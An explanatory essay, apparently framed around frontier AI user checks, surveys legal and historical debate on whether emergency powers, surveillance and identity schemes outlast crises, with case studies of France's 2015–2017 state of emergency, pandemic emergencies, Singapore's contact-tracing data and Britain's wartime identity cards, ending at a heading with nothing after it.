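# Whether security-driven monitoring and identity checks reshape open societies, and what that means for frontier AI

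## What it would mean for security measures to change an open society

An open society is a state with competitive elections, independent courts, and wide freedom to speak, associate and keep one's affairs private. When such a state faces a war, a terrorist campaign or a wave of crime, its government usually seeks powers it would not ask for otherwise. It may detain suspects without trial, read messages or make people prove who they are. Governments present most of these measures as temporary or narrow. Critics reply that the measures outlast the danger, spread to other uses and eventually change the society that adopted them.

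Lawyers, historians and economists have debated that claim for decades, mostly in the context of wars and terrorism. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because governments and companies have begun to check who uses frontier models (the most capable AI models), report some users to the police, and develop ways to track the computing power behind the models.

### Powers, records and names

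Participants in the debate often conflate measures that work quite differently. An emergency power legally permits the executive to do things it normally may not, such as impose curfews or search homes without a warrant, until the emergency ends. Monitoring means recording what people do, such as the numbers they call, the pages they read and the payments they make. Identification means attaching a name to what someone does, for example through an identity card or a passport check when they open a bank account.

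Monitoring and identification can each happen without the other. A road sensor can count cars without identifying the drivers, and a guard can check a traveller's passport without recording anything. Together they are far more powerful, because they produce named records that officials can search years later for reasons nobody had in mind at the start. A database of these records also stays until somebody deletes it, whereas an emergency power with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. An identity number is even harder to withdraw once banks, employers and clinics have built it into their forms.

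### The ratchet

The best-known theory of lasting change comes from *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the American economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs traced the growth of the US federal government in the twentieth century mainly to the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In the Hoover Institution's summary, the government raised taxes, spent more and regulated more in each crisis, then gave up much of the new power but never all of it. The Independent Institute, the think tank where Higgs is a fellow, says the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures.

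Higgs called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. According to a 2010 discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the metaphor's crucial feature is that the wheel is stable at every position, moves forward with a moderate push, and cannot move back unless the mechanism is broken. Higgs's own claim is weaker because it allows for a partial reversal after each crisis. It implies that some years after a crisis, the government's powers will be smaller than at their peak but greater than before the crisis.

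Economists tested the ratchet effect on public spending and often found no lasting jump. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, an essay for the Independent Institute, Higgs replied that they had misread the theory, which also covers the scope of government and lasting changes in institutions and beliefs. The essay's example is the generation of lawyers and academics who served in Washington during the Second World War. They went home with contacts, attitudes and a taste for power, and many of them shaped American foreign policy for decades. Spending data would not show this influence. Higgs also argued that the ratchet can be real without holding in every country and period.

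Both points are fair, but they make the theory harder to refute. If a legacy can be the outlook of a generation of officials, almost any later policy can count as evidence for the theory. Researchers can make it testable again by choosing one particular power and checking whether the state still holds it ten or twenty years after the danger has passed.

### How emergency rules reach ordinary law

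The legal scholar Oren Gross focused more on the separation between emergencies and normal times than on the size of government. Most constitutional thinking assumes that a state can keep harsh rules for terrorists, for wartime, or for one troubled province without changing ordinary law. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argued that such rules spread into ordinary law, and gave a detailed British example.

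In 1988 the British government limited the right to silence in Northern Ireland, allowing courts to hold a suspect's refusal to answer questions against him. Ministers said that terrorist groups were training their members to say nothing. But the government enacted the change as ordinary criminal law, which did not mention terrorism and covered every suspect in the province. Six years later Parliament copied the provisions almost word for word into an act for England and Wales, and the Home Secretary cited the Northern Irish rules as a model. Objections were much louder this time, though many of the objectors had not opposed the same rules when they applied only to Northern Ireland. By then, Gross thought, the public had heard the right debated for so long that it no longer seemed fundamental.

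Security measures can also change a society in other ways. Each crisis sets the starting point for the next, so a measure that once looked drastic comes to look mild beside its successor. Lawyers cite rulings from terrorism cases in burglary cases. Agencies founded for a war carry on after it. People also come to accept what they once found intolerable. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations aimed mostly at the Jewish community, whose lawyers denounced them as a grave danger to freedom. Israel kept the regulations after independence. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then opposition leader, called them Nazi and tyrannical. His government later softened the rules on detention but said that a state under siege could not do without special measures.

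Gross chose these cases to illustrate a pattern and did not count the emergency laws that lapsed on time. The Israeli example is also weak because successive governments there have held that the danger never ended, so it cannot show what happens after a danger ends. The British example is stronger because the limits on the right to silence have outlasted the conflict that prompted them. More recently, France ended a state of emergency in 2017 after writing several of its powers into permanent law, which Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes as termination "in form rather than substance".

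Gross's unusual remedy is for officials to break the law openly in a true catastrophe, then let the public decide whether to forgive or punish them. He reasons that this leaves the law intact, whereas changes that judges and legislators make to the law to fit the crisis outlast it.

### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think most of this is wrong. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they complained that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. They could not find anything that would let powers grow in a crisis and then stop them from shrinking. A legislature that grants a power can repeal it, and governments do give powers up. The United States, for example, closed its wartime internment camps for Japanese Americans and did not reopen them for the next war. The theory also requires people to consent, crisis after crisis, to changes they ought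 to know will last.

The apparent ratchet may have other causes. Posner and Vermeule attribute the long rise of executive power to technology and demography, which would have increased it with or without emergencies, and they point out that individual rights have grown over the same period. They argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should let the executive act in an emergency as long as its position has some rational basis, because the executive can move quickly and knows more about the threat. Vermeule (2008) later argued that executives usually do gain authority in emergencies, and that the proper question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them.

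That last test is good in principle but very hard to run, since nobody observes what rational legislators would have done. The complaint about mechanism is easier to check, and it fails for at least one important statute, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs presidential emergencies in the United States. Weitzman (2021) observes in *Back to Good* that, since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on how Congress may overrule the executive, even majorities in both houses cannot take the president's emergency powers away. The president can veto their resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, although the president can declare an emergency alone. A better law could fix this defect, so it does not support the idea that powers are inherently hard to remove. It does suggest that how long a power lasts depends a good deal on who has to act to end it.

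In a later exchange, Posner and Vermeule took a different line, arguing in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) that emergencies often free a country from a bad status quo. The Civil War ended slavery, the Depression brought social security and labour regulation, and women won the vote in the wake of the First World War. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument. Much of what Higgs complained about was the programmes and regulation that the Depression left behind. Both sides therefore accept that emergencies cause lasting changes, and much of their disagreement is about whether those changes are welcome.

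Their opponent in that exchange, the constitutional lawyer Mark Tushnet, had already offered a third view in *Defending Korematsu?* (Tushnet 2003). (*Korematsu* is the 1944 Supreme Court decision that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.) He described a process of social learning that is the opposite of a ratchet. The government overreacts, the courts go along, and in calmer times the country decides that both were wrong. That memory makes people more sceptical in the next crisis, so the measures are narrower. Free speech fits the pattern best. American courts upheld the convictions of war critics around 1919 and of Communist Party leaders in 1951, then tightened the standard step by step. By the end of the 1960s, the state could punish advocacy only if it was both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

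If Tushnet is right, later emergencies should bring milder measures than earlier ones. But the lessons may be too specific, since a country could learn not to jail dissenters without learning anything about the use of databases. Countries also need calmer periods to learn, and Tushnet himself remarked that the "war on terrorism" resembles a standing condition, like the war on crime, more than a war with an end. Emergency powers cannot recede after a danger that is never declared over, and the case for judicial deference is much weaker if the emergency is permanent.

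### Change without a new law

A society can also change while its statutes stay the same, through function creep, which is the use of a power, database or identifier for purposes other than the one that justified it. Gross thought this became more likely as a law aged and the crisis behind it faded from memory. American officials, for example, once used the Feed and Forage Act of 1861 to fund the invasion of Cambodia. Israel's government received the power to issue emergency regulations in 1948 and for about a quarter of a century used it sparingly, mostly for security. After the 1973 war it began to use the power almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar who reviewed the compulsory work orders found that many were issued without any special urgency, and wrote of a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could now skip the tedium of negotiating.

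A new use for a security measure can be legitimate. A legislature may openly debate and approve a second purpose, and a database that helps find missing children may be worth having even if it was built for something else. The worrying cases are those where nobody made a decision that voters could see.

The chilling effect is the lawful speech, reading or association that citizens give up because they think they may be watched. It can occur even if no official misuses anything or looks at all. The effect is easy to assert but hard to measure, since an article that someone decides not to read leaves no trace. Researchers have to infer it from experiments or from sudden changes in behaviour after people learn of a surveillance programme. It may also wear off. Gross feared something close to the opposite, a public so used to emergency rule that it stops objecting, which would look much like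 contentment from outside.

### Whose liberty, and whose security

Politicians of all parties describe these choices as striking a balance between liberty and security, an image the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked in a 2003 article. A balance suggests that each person gives up a little of his own freedom for a little more of his own safety, but often a minority, such as immigrants from particular countries, loses the freedom while everyone else gains the safety. The majority is then gaining security at the expense of other people's liberty, which is much more suspect and much easier to vote for. Gross (2020), in *Emergency's Challenges*, likewise counts the division into "us" and "them" among the standing dangers of emergencies. The history of the right to silence shows how such a division can make a measure easier to pass before it spreads.

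Waldron also asked what people mean by security in a later article, *Safety and Security*. He starts with the idea of staying alive and finds it too narrow. Security may also include protection of a way of life, freedom from fear, and some assurance that the safety will last, and it matters how widely a society distributes it.

In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, the philosopher Tamar Meisels shares Waldron's doubts about balance but draws a different conclusion. She reasons from a social contract, in which people accept government for the sake of safety and have no liberty to weigh without it. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* extends the dispute to surveillance, where people readily assume that every addition to government power takes away some liberty. Waldron's point about distribution applies most strongly to measures aimed at a group. When every passenger goes through the same airport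 scanner, roughly the same people bear the burden and benefit, so the image of balance works reasonably well.

### Putting the theories to cases

Five questions help to sort these theories out when put to an actual measure.

- How long did it last?
- What did officials come to use it for?
- Did people behave differently because of it?
- Who could check it?
- What security did it buy?

How long a measure lasts bears on the ratchet and on social learning. Its later uses bear on function creep and on Gross's leaks, and its effect on behaviour bears on the chilling effect. The question about checks matters because most proposed safeguards assume that someone outside the executive can see what is happening. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* reviews several proposals by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: systematic cost–benefit analysis, formal approval by the legislature, and judicial scepticism towards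 restrictions on particular groups. Each is weaker when officials are allowed to keep the relevant facts secret.

Critics tend not to ask whether a measure improves security. Without asking that, they cannot rebut Posner and Vermeule, since a power that lasts because it works is a sensible adjustment. Good answers are scarce, because a year without incident is compatible both with a measure that works and with a threat that was never large. Officials can also badly misread the absence of incidents. Tushnet recalls that the general who recommended interning Japanese Americans took the absence of any sabotage as confirmation that sabotage was coming.

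Tushnet worried that the few famous episodes everyone cites may mislead, and that a look at every period of perceived threat might show a far more random set of responses. The political scientists Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Gary King instead counted Supreme Court decisions on civil rights and liberties from 1941 to 1999. In a 2002 draft, they found that in cases prominent enough for the front page of *The New York Times*, the party alleging a violation won 60.4% of the time in wartime and 56.3% in peacetime. Tushnet objected that such a count gives a minor case the same weight as *Korematsu*. The version they published in 2005 reversed the main finding, concluding that the court did curtail rights more in wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war.

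Counting has its own problems, but famous cases can still mislead. Writers remember internment camps and secret wiretaps, but few write books about powers that expired on schedule. Anyone who studied only the measures that survived would conclude that governments never give up security powers. For a fair test, researchers also have to include measures that governments withdrew, such as Britain's wartime identity cards, and examine why some measures ended while others lasted.

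## States of emergency: France since 2015 and the cross-country record

A state of emergency is easier to study than most security measures, because it starts on a known date and the government has to renew it or let it lapse. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept it for almost two years. Parliament required the government to report how it used its emergency powers, so there is a good record of what officials did and to whom.

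### Two years of searches and house arrests

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris and injured nearly 500. The government declared a state of emergency that night. *La France sous état d’urgence (14 novembre 2015-1er novembre 2017)* (Hennette-Vauchez, 2018) traces the legal regime behind it to the Algerian war. Prefects, who represent the central state in each département, could order police to search homes without a judge's warrant. The interior minister could put people under house arrest without charge. Officials could also close places of worship, seize weapons and set up security zones around large events.

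Within a week parliament had extended the emergency for three months and loosened the test for house arrest. The law had required a person's activity to be dangerous, but now officials needed only serious reasons to think the person's behaviour posed a threat.

In about three months, the police carried out 3,320 searches, made 394 arrests and seized 560 weapons, while the minister ordered 358 house arrests, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The document credited the measures with disrupting the networks that supported terrorists and, above all, with producing intelligence about radicalised people. But these early searches led to only a handful of terrorism investigations, and most of the prosecutions were for drugs or unlicensed weapons.

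Searches then became less frequent, partly because the police had fewer targets left. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, also struck down the rule that let police copy data from computers and phones. According to an Assemblée nationale report, this removed part of the reason for searching. When parliament renewed the state of emergency in May, it left out the search power.

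On 14 July President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into the Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The following week Parliament renewed the emergency for six months and, according to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, rewrote the rules on seized data so that searches became worthwhile again.

According to the Sénat's *Bilan de l’État d’urgence*, a summary by the upper house's law committee, prefects ordered 590 searches after 22 July 2016. These led to 65 judicial proceedings, 25 of them for terrorism offences, a category that in French law includes publicly praising terrorism. About one search in 24 therefore produced a terrorism case. That is a respectable yield for preventive searches, but police could have obtained an ordinary warrant in some of these cases, and nobody knows how many. Judges now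 had to approve the use of copied data, and they granted 81 of the 87 requests they had decided.

House arrests followed a similar pattern. By the end of April 2016, the minister had placed 404 people under house arrest, 374 of them for suspected involvement in radical Islamism. On 30 June 2017, 62 people were still under house arrest, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l'état d'urgence* (2017). That summer, a deputy told the Assemblée nationale that prefects had ordered only 161 searches since the previous renewal, about six months earlier.

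The emergency went on long after officials had stopped using most of its powers, and the reasons for keeping it changed. In the summer of 2016 ministers wanted to keep it for a football championship and the Tour de France. That December an Assemblée nationale report argued that it was still necessary for the coming elections, even though parliament had since passed permanent counterterrorism laws. In July 2017 parliament renewed it for the sixth and last time, to give itself time to pass a replacement.

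It is hard to tell whether the emergency prevented attacks. The Nice attack took place during it, and one speaker in the debate on the last renewal acknowledged that people doubted its value for such reasons (Assemblée nationale, *Première séance du jeudi 06 juillet 2017*, 2017). But a measure that fails to stop every attack may still stop some. The think tank Terra Nova (2018) objected to relying on the official count of foiled plots and called for stronger parliamentary scrutiny. Parliament had done better at scrutiny than most legislatures do. Its investigators obtained details of every search and house arrest since the first night. According to the Assemblée nationale, the minister's own office did not have these details at first.

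### Climate and labour protesters

Two weeks after the attacks, Paris hosted COP21, the United Nations climate conference. The government put 27 people under house arrest to protect the conference. Several went to court, arguing that environmental protest had nothing to do with jihadist attacks. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against them. It held that the law did not require a person's conduct to be linked to the danger that had led to the emergency, and it accepted that the terrorist threat had left the police with few officers to spare for violent demonstrations.

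The following spring, prefects used another of their powers, which let them bar named people from an area, against people protesting a labour law reform. Amnesty International counted more than six hundred such orders by May 2017, most of them connected with those protests. In June 2017 the Constitutional Council struck down the clause authorising the orders, and parliament replaced it with one that required officials to consider a person's work and family life.

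Private citizens also took the emergency beyond its official measures. The Défenseur des droits' *Bilan des saisines consécutives à l’état d’urgence et action du Défenseur* (2016), a report to parliament by the public ombudsman, covers nearly 70 complaints. Of these, 34 concerned searches and 16 concerned house arrests. Another 17 concerned events that the emergency did not directly authorise, such as a person's exclusion from a cinema.

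The term "function creep" only loosely fits the use of emergency powers against protesters. The French statute referred to public order in general, so this wider use was lawful from the first night. The deputies who voted for the extension within days of a massacre were presumably thinking of jihadists, but the text they passed also covered environmentalists, so nobody had to seek a new power or explain a new purpose to parliament.

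### The move into ordinary law

By the autumn of 2017 the state of emergency had lasted longer than any before it, passing the previous record of 18 months under General de Gaulle. The interior minister, Gérard Collomb, presented the government's bill at the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 25 septembre 2017* (2017). He cited the Conseil d'État's view that an emergency is by nature limited in time, and raised the possibility that an even graver event could occur while one was already in force. He proposed ending the emergency and putting a number of its measures into ordinary law.

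The act of 30 October 2017 kept four of the main emergency powers, with changes. Prefects can still have a home searched, but a judge in Paris has to authorise it first. The minister can still restrict the movements of someone who faces no charge, but can no longer confine him to his home for up to twelve hours a day. The person must stay within a set area, which cannot be smaller than his municipality, and can be made to report to the police up to once a day. These restrictions can last at most a year in total. The act also lets officials close places of worship and set up security perimeters. All four powers can be used only to prevent terrorism, so the minister could not use them against a climate campaigner, as he used the emergency powers in 2015.

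The act's four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020 under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Parliament first extended them by seven months because of the pandemic, then removed the expiry date in July 2021, so they remain in force in 2026, nine years after the national emergency ended. The Transnational Institute's *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent* treats the original act as the moment when temporary restrictions became permanent, but in law that happened with the 2021 change. Parliament also tried in 2021 to let the minister keep some released terrorist convicts under control orders for two years instead of one, but the Constitutional Council refused to allow it. Officials used the orders heavily around the 2024 Paris Olympics.

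The outcome roughly fits Higgs's ratchet, since the state's powers are smaller than at the peak but larger than before the attacks. Temple University's verdict that the emergency ended only in form is too harsh on the searches, which now need a judge's prior approval. That approval is much of the difference between an ordinary search and an emergency one. The verdict is fairer on the control orders, because before 2015 the French state could not, in peacetime and without a criminal case, order a citizen to stay in one town and report to the police because of what intelligence officers believed about him. The sunset clause forced parliament to debate the powers again, as intended, and parliament chose to keep them.

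France has given up other emergency powers. It ended its separate pandemic emergency, and the legal regime created for it, in the summer of 2022. When riots broke out in New Caledonia in May 2024, the government used the 1955 statute there for twelve days and did not ask parliament for an extension. The pandemic had visibly eased by 2022, and nearly every voter had lived under the restrictions. Terrorism has no such end point, and control orders apply to a few hundred people whom most voters will never meet. France probably kept its counter-terrorism powers more for these reasons than because the state is generally reluctant to give up power.

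### Whether emergencies erode democracies

France remained a democracy throughout, but many countries that declare emergencies do not. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Their measure of erosion comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that draws on the assessments of more than 3,000 country experts. Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of the work in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). In that version, they used these assessments to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or outright breakdown over about forty years. Most were gradual, with elected rulers wearing down the constraints on their own power. The statistical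 model controlled for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality.

The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, it would have a 3.5% chance in a year under an emergency. The estimate is also not very firm, since the 2019 version put the increase at 59% using the same number of countries and the same years. Lührmann and Rooney also reported that 86% of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency went on to collapse. That figure covers only countries already in serious trouble, so it isn't the chance that a country declaring an emergency will collapse.

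The larger difficulty is establishing causation, because a leader who wants to weaken the courts and jail opponents has good reason to declare an emergency, and might well have done these things without one. Lührmann and Rooney use Turkey as an example. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan's government used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people. It also jailed more than 40,000 and closed 1,500 civil groups. The decrees plainly sped up the purge, but Erdoğan had already been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the start of Hungary's rapid democratic decline to 2010, when Viktor Orbán took office, a decade before he declared an emergency over Covid-19.

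A crisis can also do the damage directly. An insurgency or a coup attempt prompts a state of emergency, but it also frightens voters, strengthens the army and discredits moderates. Controlling for national income and inequality does not remove this problem, and no control variable captures what a leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem in the 2019 version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, where they likened emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse.

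One way to avoid this problem is to study emergencies whose cause no politician chose. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, the political scientist Patrick Peltz did this for consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made events at home were. This counts against the idea that declaring an emergency erodes democracy in itself. It does not rule it out, because flood powers are of little use against a government's opponents, while powers against "subversion" are much more useful. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

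### What emergency powers do to rights

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied states of emergency across a much wider range of countries. About 90% of constitutions contain emergency rules, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their book on the subject. Bjørnskov and Voigt score these rules on an index. Half of it measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, which depends on how many people must agree, whose approval it needs and how many situations qualify. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament or censoring the press.

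Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency*, studied how 79 countries with Western-style constitutions responded to terrorist attacks. More attacks made a state of emergency more likely, though governments were less inclined to declare one in an election year, presumably because they thought voters would dislike it. Emergencies generally brought substantially more repression, and countries under one were also more likely to suffer further attacks.

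The cross-country data show no sign that emergencies give the protection governments promise, which is awkward for anyone who defends them on security grounds. But the finding on terrorism does not show that emergencies provoke it, because governments declare them when they expect more attacks, and they are often right. The finding on repression is less open to this objection, since much of what an emergency permits, such as detention without charge, is repression by any ordinary definition.

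France passed a new counterterrorism law in 2017. Across some eighty countries with Western-style constitutions, there was no robust link between passing such laws and a decline in civil liberties from 1970 to 2014. Terrorist attacks were associated with a decline, which suggests that what governments do after an attack matters more than the laws parliament passes. However, the data only count laws, so a statute that lengthens a prison sentence counts the same as one that allows house arrest without trial.

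In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier level of rights after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share recovered very quickly, but others took a long time, and some may never have recovered. Recovery was slower in countries whose constitutions give the executive more power during an emergency. This is the best single piece of evidence against the view that emergencies always reduce rights permanently, and it also suggests that the way a constitution is drafted affects recovery.

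Governments do not always follow the constitutional rules on emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful emergencies were also more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because a government with more requirements to meet has more ways to break the law.

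### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 much of the world declared states of emergency within weeks because of the pandemic. Since leaders did not choose the timing, it is easier than in most crises to separate the effect of an emergency from the motives of the person declaring it.

Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* responded to Higgs's theory with a survey of orders issued by nearly 60 democracies. In the passage that Democracy Digest reprinted, it reported that more than 90% of them included sunset clauses. The exceptions were Costa Rica, Hungary, Poland, Slovenia and the United States. Most of the clauses set limits of between 15 days and three months, but New Zealand's limit was seven days and Britain's was two years.

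Many emergencies then ended. In *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm that monitors democracy, counted as many as 93 in March 2020 and an average of 51 after the beginning of July. Some European governments ended theirs in stages. Latvia had notified the Council of Europe that it was suspending parts of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the Council, Latvia lifted the suspension for most of its restrictions on assembly and education in May and early June 2020, and for everything else on 10 June.

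International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022) covered 166 countries, 59% of which declared some kind of legal emergency. By March 2022, 20% had kept their first emergency in force throughout and another 44% had ended one and declared another. Those two shares add up to more than 59%, so they must be percentages of the countries that had declared an emergency. On that reading, a little over a third had ended theirs and not declared another. The figures mix democracies with other regimes, and a country that declared a second emergency may have had good reason, since later waves were much larger. But International IDEA also found that by the Omicron wave the number of emergencies no longer followed the number of cases.

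Some governments kept their emergency powers longer. Rights groups in many European Union countries told Liberties, a campaign network, that their governments had not given up their Covid powers after the crisis ended. Hungary ended its pandemic emergency in 2022, but only after declaring a new one over the war in neighbouring Ukraine. In the United States, Congress passed a resolution to end the national emergency, and President Biden signed it in April 2023.

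States of emergency were not associated with more violations of civil liberties, the most striking result for the argument about erosion. In *A Tale of Two Years*, an International IDEA article, Hirakawa (2022) reported that most countries with a significant decline in civil liberties had never declared one. For the first two years of the pandemic, Turkey relied on a 90-year-old public health law, with little scrutiny from parliament or the courts, and used the pandemic as an excuse to repress opponents. Botswana declared a formal emergency, broadcast the parliamentary debate live, renewed the emergency every six months and let it expire in September 2021. With a formal declaration, the public at least knows that the government is claiming unusual powers, and in most systems parliament can vote on it.

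Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more common among democracies than elsewhere, the reverse of the earlier pattern. A stronger rule of law also raised the risk. One possible explanation is that democratic governments were acting in haste under strict legal limits, while autocrats had such permissive rules that they seldom needed to break them. However, Maerz, in *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding*, found that most democracies committed no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, in the first four months. Governments that violated those standards did not have lower death rates.

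This encouraging evidence may not carry over to terrorism. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2020) argued that a pandemic constrains the executive in ways that a security crisis does not. A pandemic moves slowly, knowledge about it is spread among many people, and the national government needs local authorities to carry out its decisions. In a security crisis, the executive has the secret intelligence and commands the forces that act on it.

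### Singapore's contact-tracing records

During the pandemic, governments also collected data that could outlast the restrictions. About half the countries in International IDEA's survey introduced a contact-tracing app, which records whose phones have been near each other so that health officials can warn people who may have caught the virus.

Singapore launched TraceTogether, one of the first contact-tracing apps, in March 2020. Ministers assured the public that officials would use the data only for contact tracing, and nearly four-fifths of residents came to use the app or a small token that did the same job. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary code of criminal procedure. They had already done so in a murder investigation. The minister responsible for the programme admitted that he had not thought of the code when he gave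 his assurance.

An existing police power already applied to any record held by the state or a citizen, so it covered this data from the start without a new law. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, which was less access than the code allowed but still more than had been promised. The government shut the system down in early 2023 and deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

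Singapore, which has had the same governing party since 1959, is not a fully open society, but something similar happened in Germany. In late 2021, police in Mainz obtained guest data from Luca, a check-in app for restaurants, while looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall. German law already prohibited this, and the prosecutors apologised. Apps built on Apple and Google's system were much harder to misuse this way because they stored random codes on each phone, so there was no list of names for the authorities to request.

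### What the numbers can tell a stable democracy

Very little of the cross-country work covers countries like France. Long-established, wealthy democracies had few episodes of serious erosion before 2016, so Lührmann and Rooney's estimate rests mainly on younger and weaker ones. Strong democracies also declare fewer emergencies. International IDEA found that during the pandemic, mid-range and weak democracies and hybrid regimes relied on them most, while the strongest democracies tended to pass ordinary legislation instead. A 75% increase in average risk may therefore be far too high for Denmark and too low for a country whose president is already in open conflict with the courts. The strength of a country's courts and opposition is a better guide to the risk than whether it has declared an emergency.

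The measures are also too coarse to detect what happened in France. Experts who rate a whole country on its elections, courts and press will hardly change their scores when the government confines 404 people out of some 66 million. France held free elections in 2017, and its judges struck down parts of the emergency law while it was in force. French democracy could have survived intact while a small, mostly Muslim minority lived under restrictions that the rest of the population never noticed.

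For the same reason, a quick return to earlier levels of rights does not prove that a government gave up its emergency powers. A country's ratings can recover fully while control orders remain in law, and a later minister may use them more freely. Judging whether an emergency changed a stable democracy requires reading the statutes that followed it and finding out how many people they affect and whether a judge must approve their use first.

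## Britain's wartime identity cards and their abolition

Britain's wartime identity card affected far more people than French control orders do, because every man, woman and child had one. A constable could demand to see it without a judge's approval or any suspicion. The government introduced the card in September 1939 and abolished it more than six years after the war ended.

### The 1939 Act

Britain had first tried a national register in 1915, when the Cabinet was arguing about conscription and wanted to know how many men were still available to fight. Ministers lost interest once they had a figure, about 1.4 million in England and Wales. People mislaid their cards or left them in coat pockets, as the historian Jon Agar recounts in *Identity cards in Britain*. Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the second register, studied this failure and wrote in 1934 that a register with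 little peacetime value of its own needed a "parasitic vitality", drawn from institutions that people already relied on.

Parliament passed the *National Registration Act, 1939* two days after Britain declared war. The register listed each person's name, sex, age, occupation, address, marital status and membership of the reserves or civil defence. Householders filled in a form on 29 September, and about 65,000 enumerators collected the forms and handed out the cards.

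The card held little more than a name, an address and a number, with no photograph, date of birth or nationality. Vivian wanted it that way because an official who doubted a card could ask the bearer for his date of birth and check the answer against the register. Someone using a stolen card would have to guess.

Agar says the register originally had three purposes: conscription, national security and rationing. The act itself lists none. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament, the health minister spoke mostly of counting the workforce, distributing food and keeping evacuated children in touch with their parents. As with the French emergency statute, the register's later uses did not require a new law.

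Some MPs disliked the idea of police stopping people in the street. The minister agreed to give anyone without a card 48 hours to produce it at a police station, and to lower the maximum penalty to a month in prison and a £5 fine. The 1915 act had expired with the war, but the new one would last until ministers issued an Order in Council, a decree in the King's name, declaring the emergency over. Sir Archibald Southby, a critic of the bill, praised only the clause on how it would end, which he wrongly took to mean that the act would lapse with the fighting.

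### Ration books and 39 agencies

People had to show an identity card at a local office to renew a ration book, so anyone who threw the card away would soon have been unable to buy rationed food legally. Vivian believed that the state could not prosecute a whole population, and that people would keep their details up to date only if they gained something by it. Tying the card to rationing worked much better than threatening fines, but it also means that high compliance is poor evidence that people approved of the card.

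Once nearly everyone had a card, other offices began asking for it because it was convenient. By 1949 people needed a card to get a passport, join a council housing list or withdraw money from the Post Office Savings Bank. According to Agar, 39 government agencies were using the records eleven years after the act.

Less information changed hands than the number of agencies might suggest. Christine Bellamy worked through the departments' files for a 2019 article, which *Registration* (barnoldlaw, 2019) quotes at length. By 1951 the register's staff had given the Ministry of National Insurance 750,000 addresses and 1.3 million dates of birth. Apart from such routine notices, they gave other agencies, including the police and the security services, only about 100,000 addresses in the register's whole life. They refused requests from the Inland Revenue and from debt collectors. George North,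 Vivian's successor, feared that people would stop reporting changes of address once they knew that officials might use the information against them.

North's motive was practical, but it probably protected privacy better than the act did, because the act let the minister authorise any disclosure. Agar is more pessimistic and says that officials often granted requests for disclosure about less serious matters. Bellamy concedes that nobody can know how well local offices followed the rules.

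North had less success with the police. An order of May 1941 let them demand cards over minor traffic offences, even parking, and the Metropolitan Police used the numbers to keep an index of offending motorists. Aneurin Bevan, the minister responsible for the register after the war, strongly disliked this. Statewatch's *identity cards in the uk* reprints his 1947 remark to the Commons that an internal passport was more objectionable than an external one. He tried and failed to abolish the police power, but continued to defend the register in public.

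People's experience of the card varied widely. In 1951, one peer said no one had ever asked to see his, and another said he had been asked once. But *Harry Willcock* (Egan, 2014) describes police rounding up young women in London's West End who could not prove who they were. Officers tended to assume that anyone without a card was a deserter or a criminal, which left Gypsies especially open to harassment.

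### Willcock v Muckle

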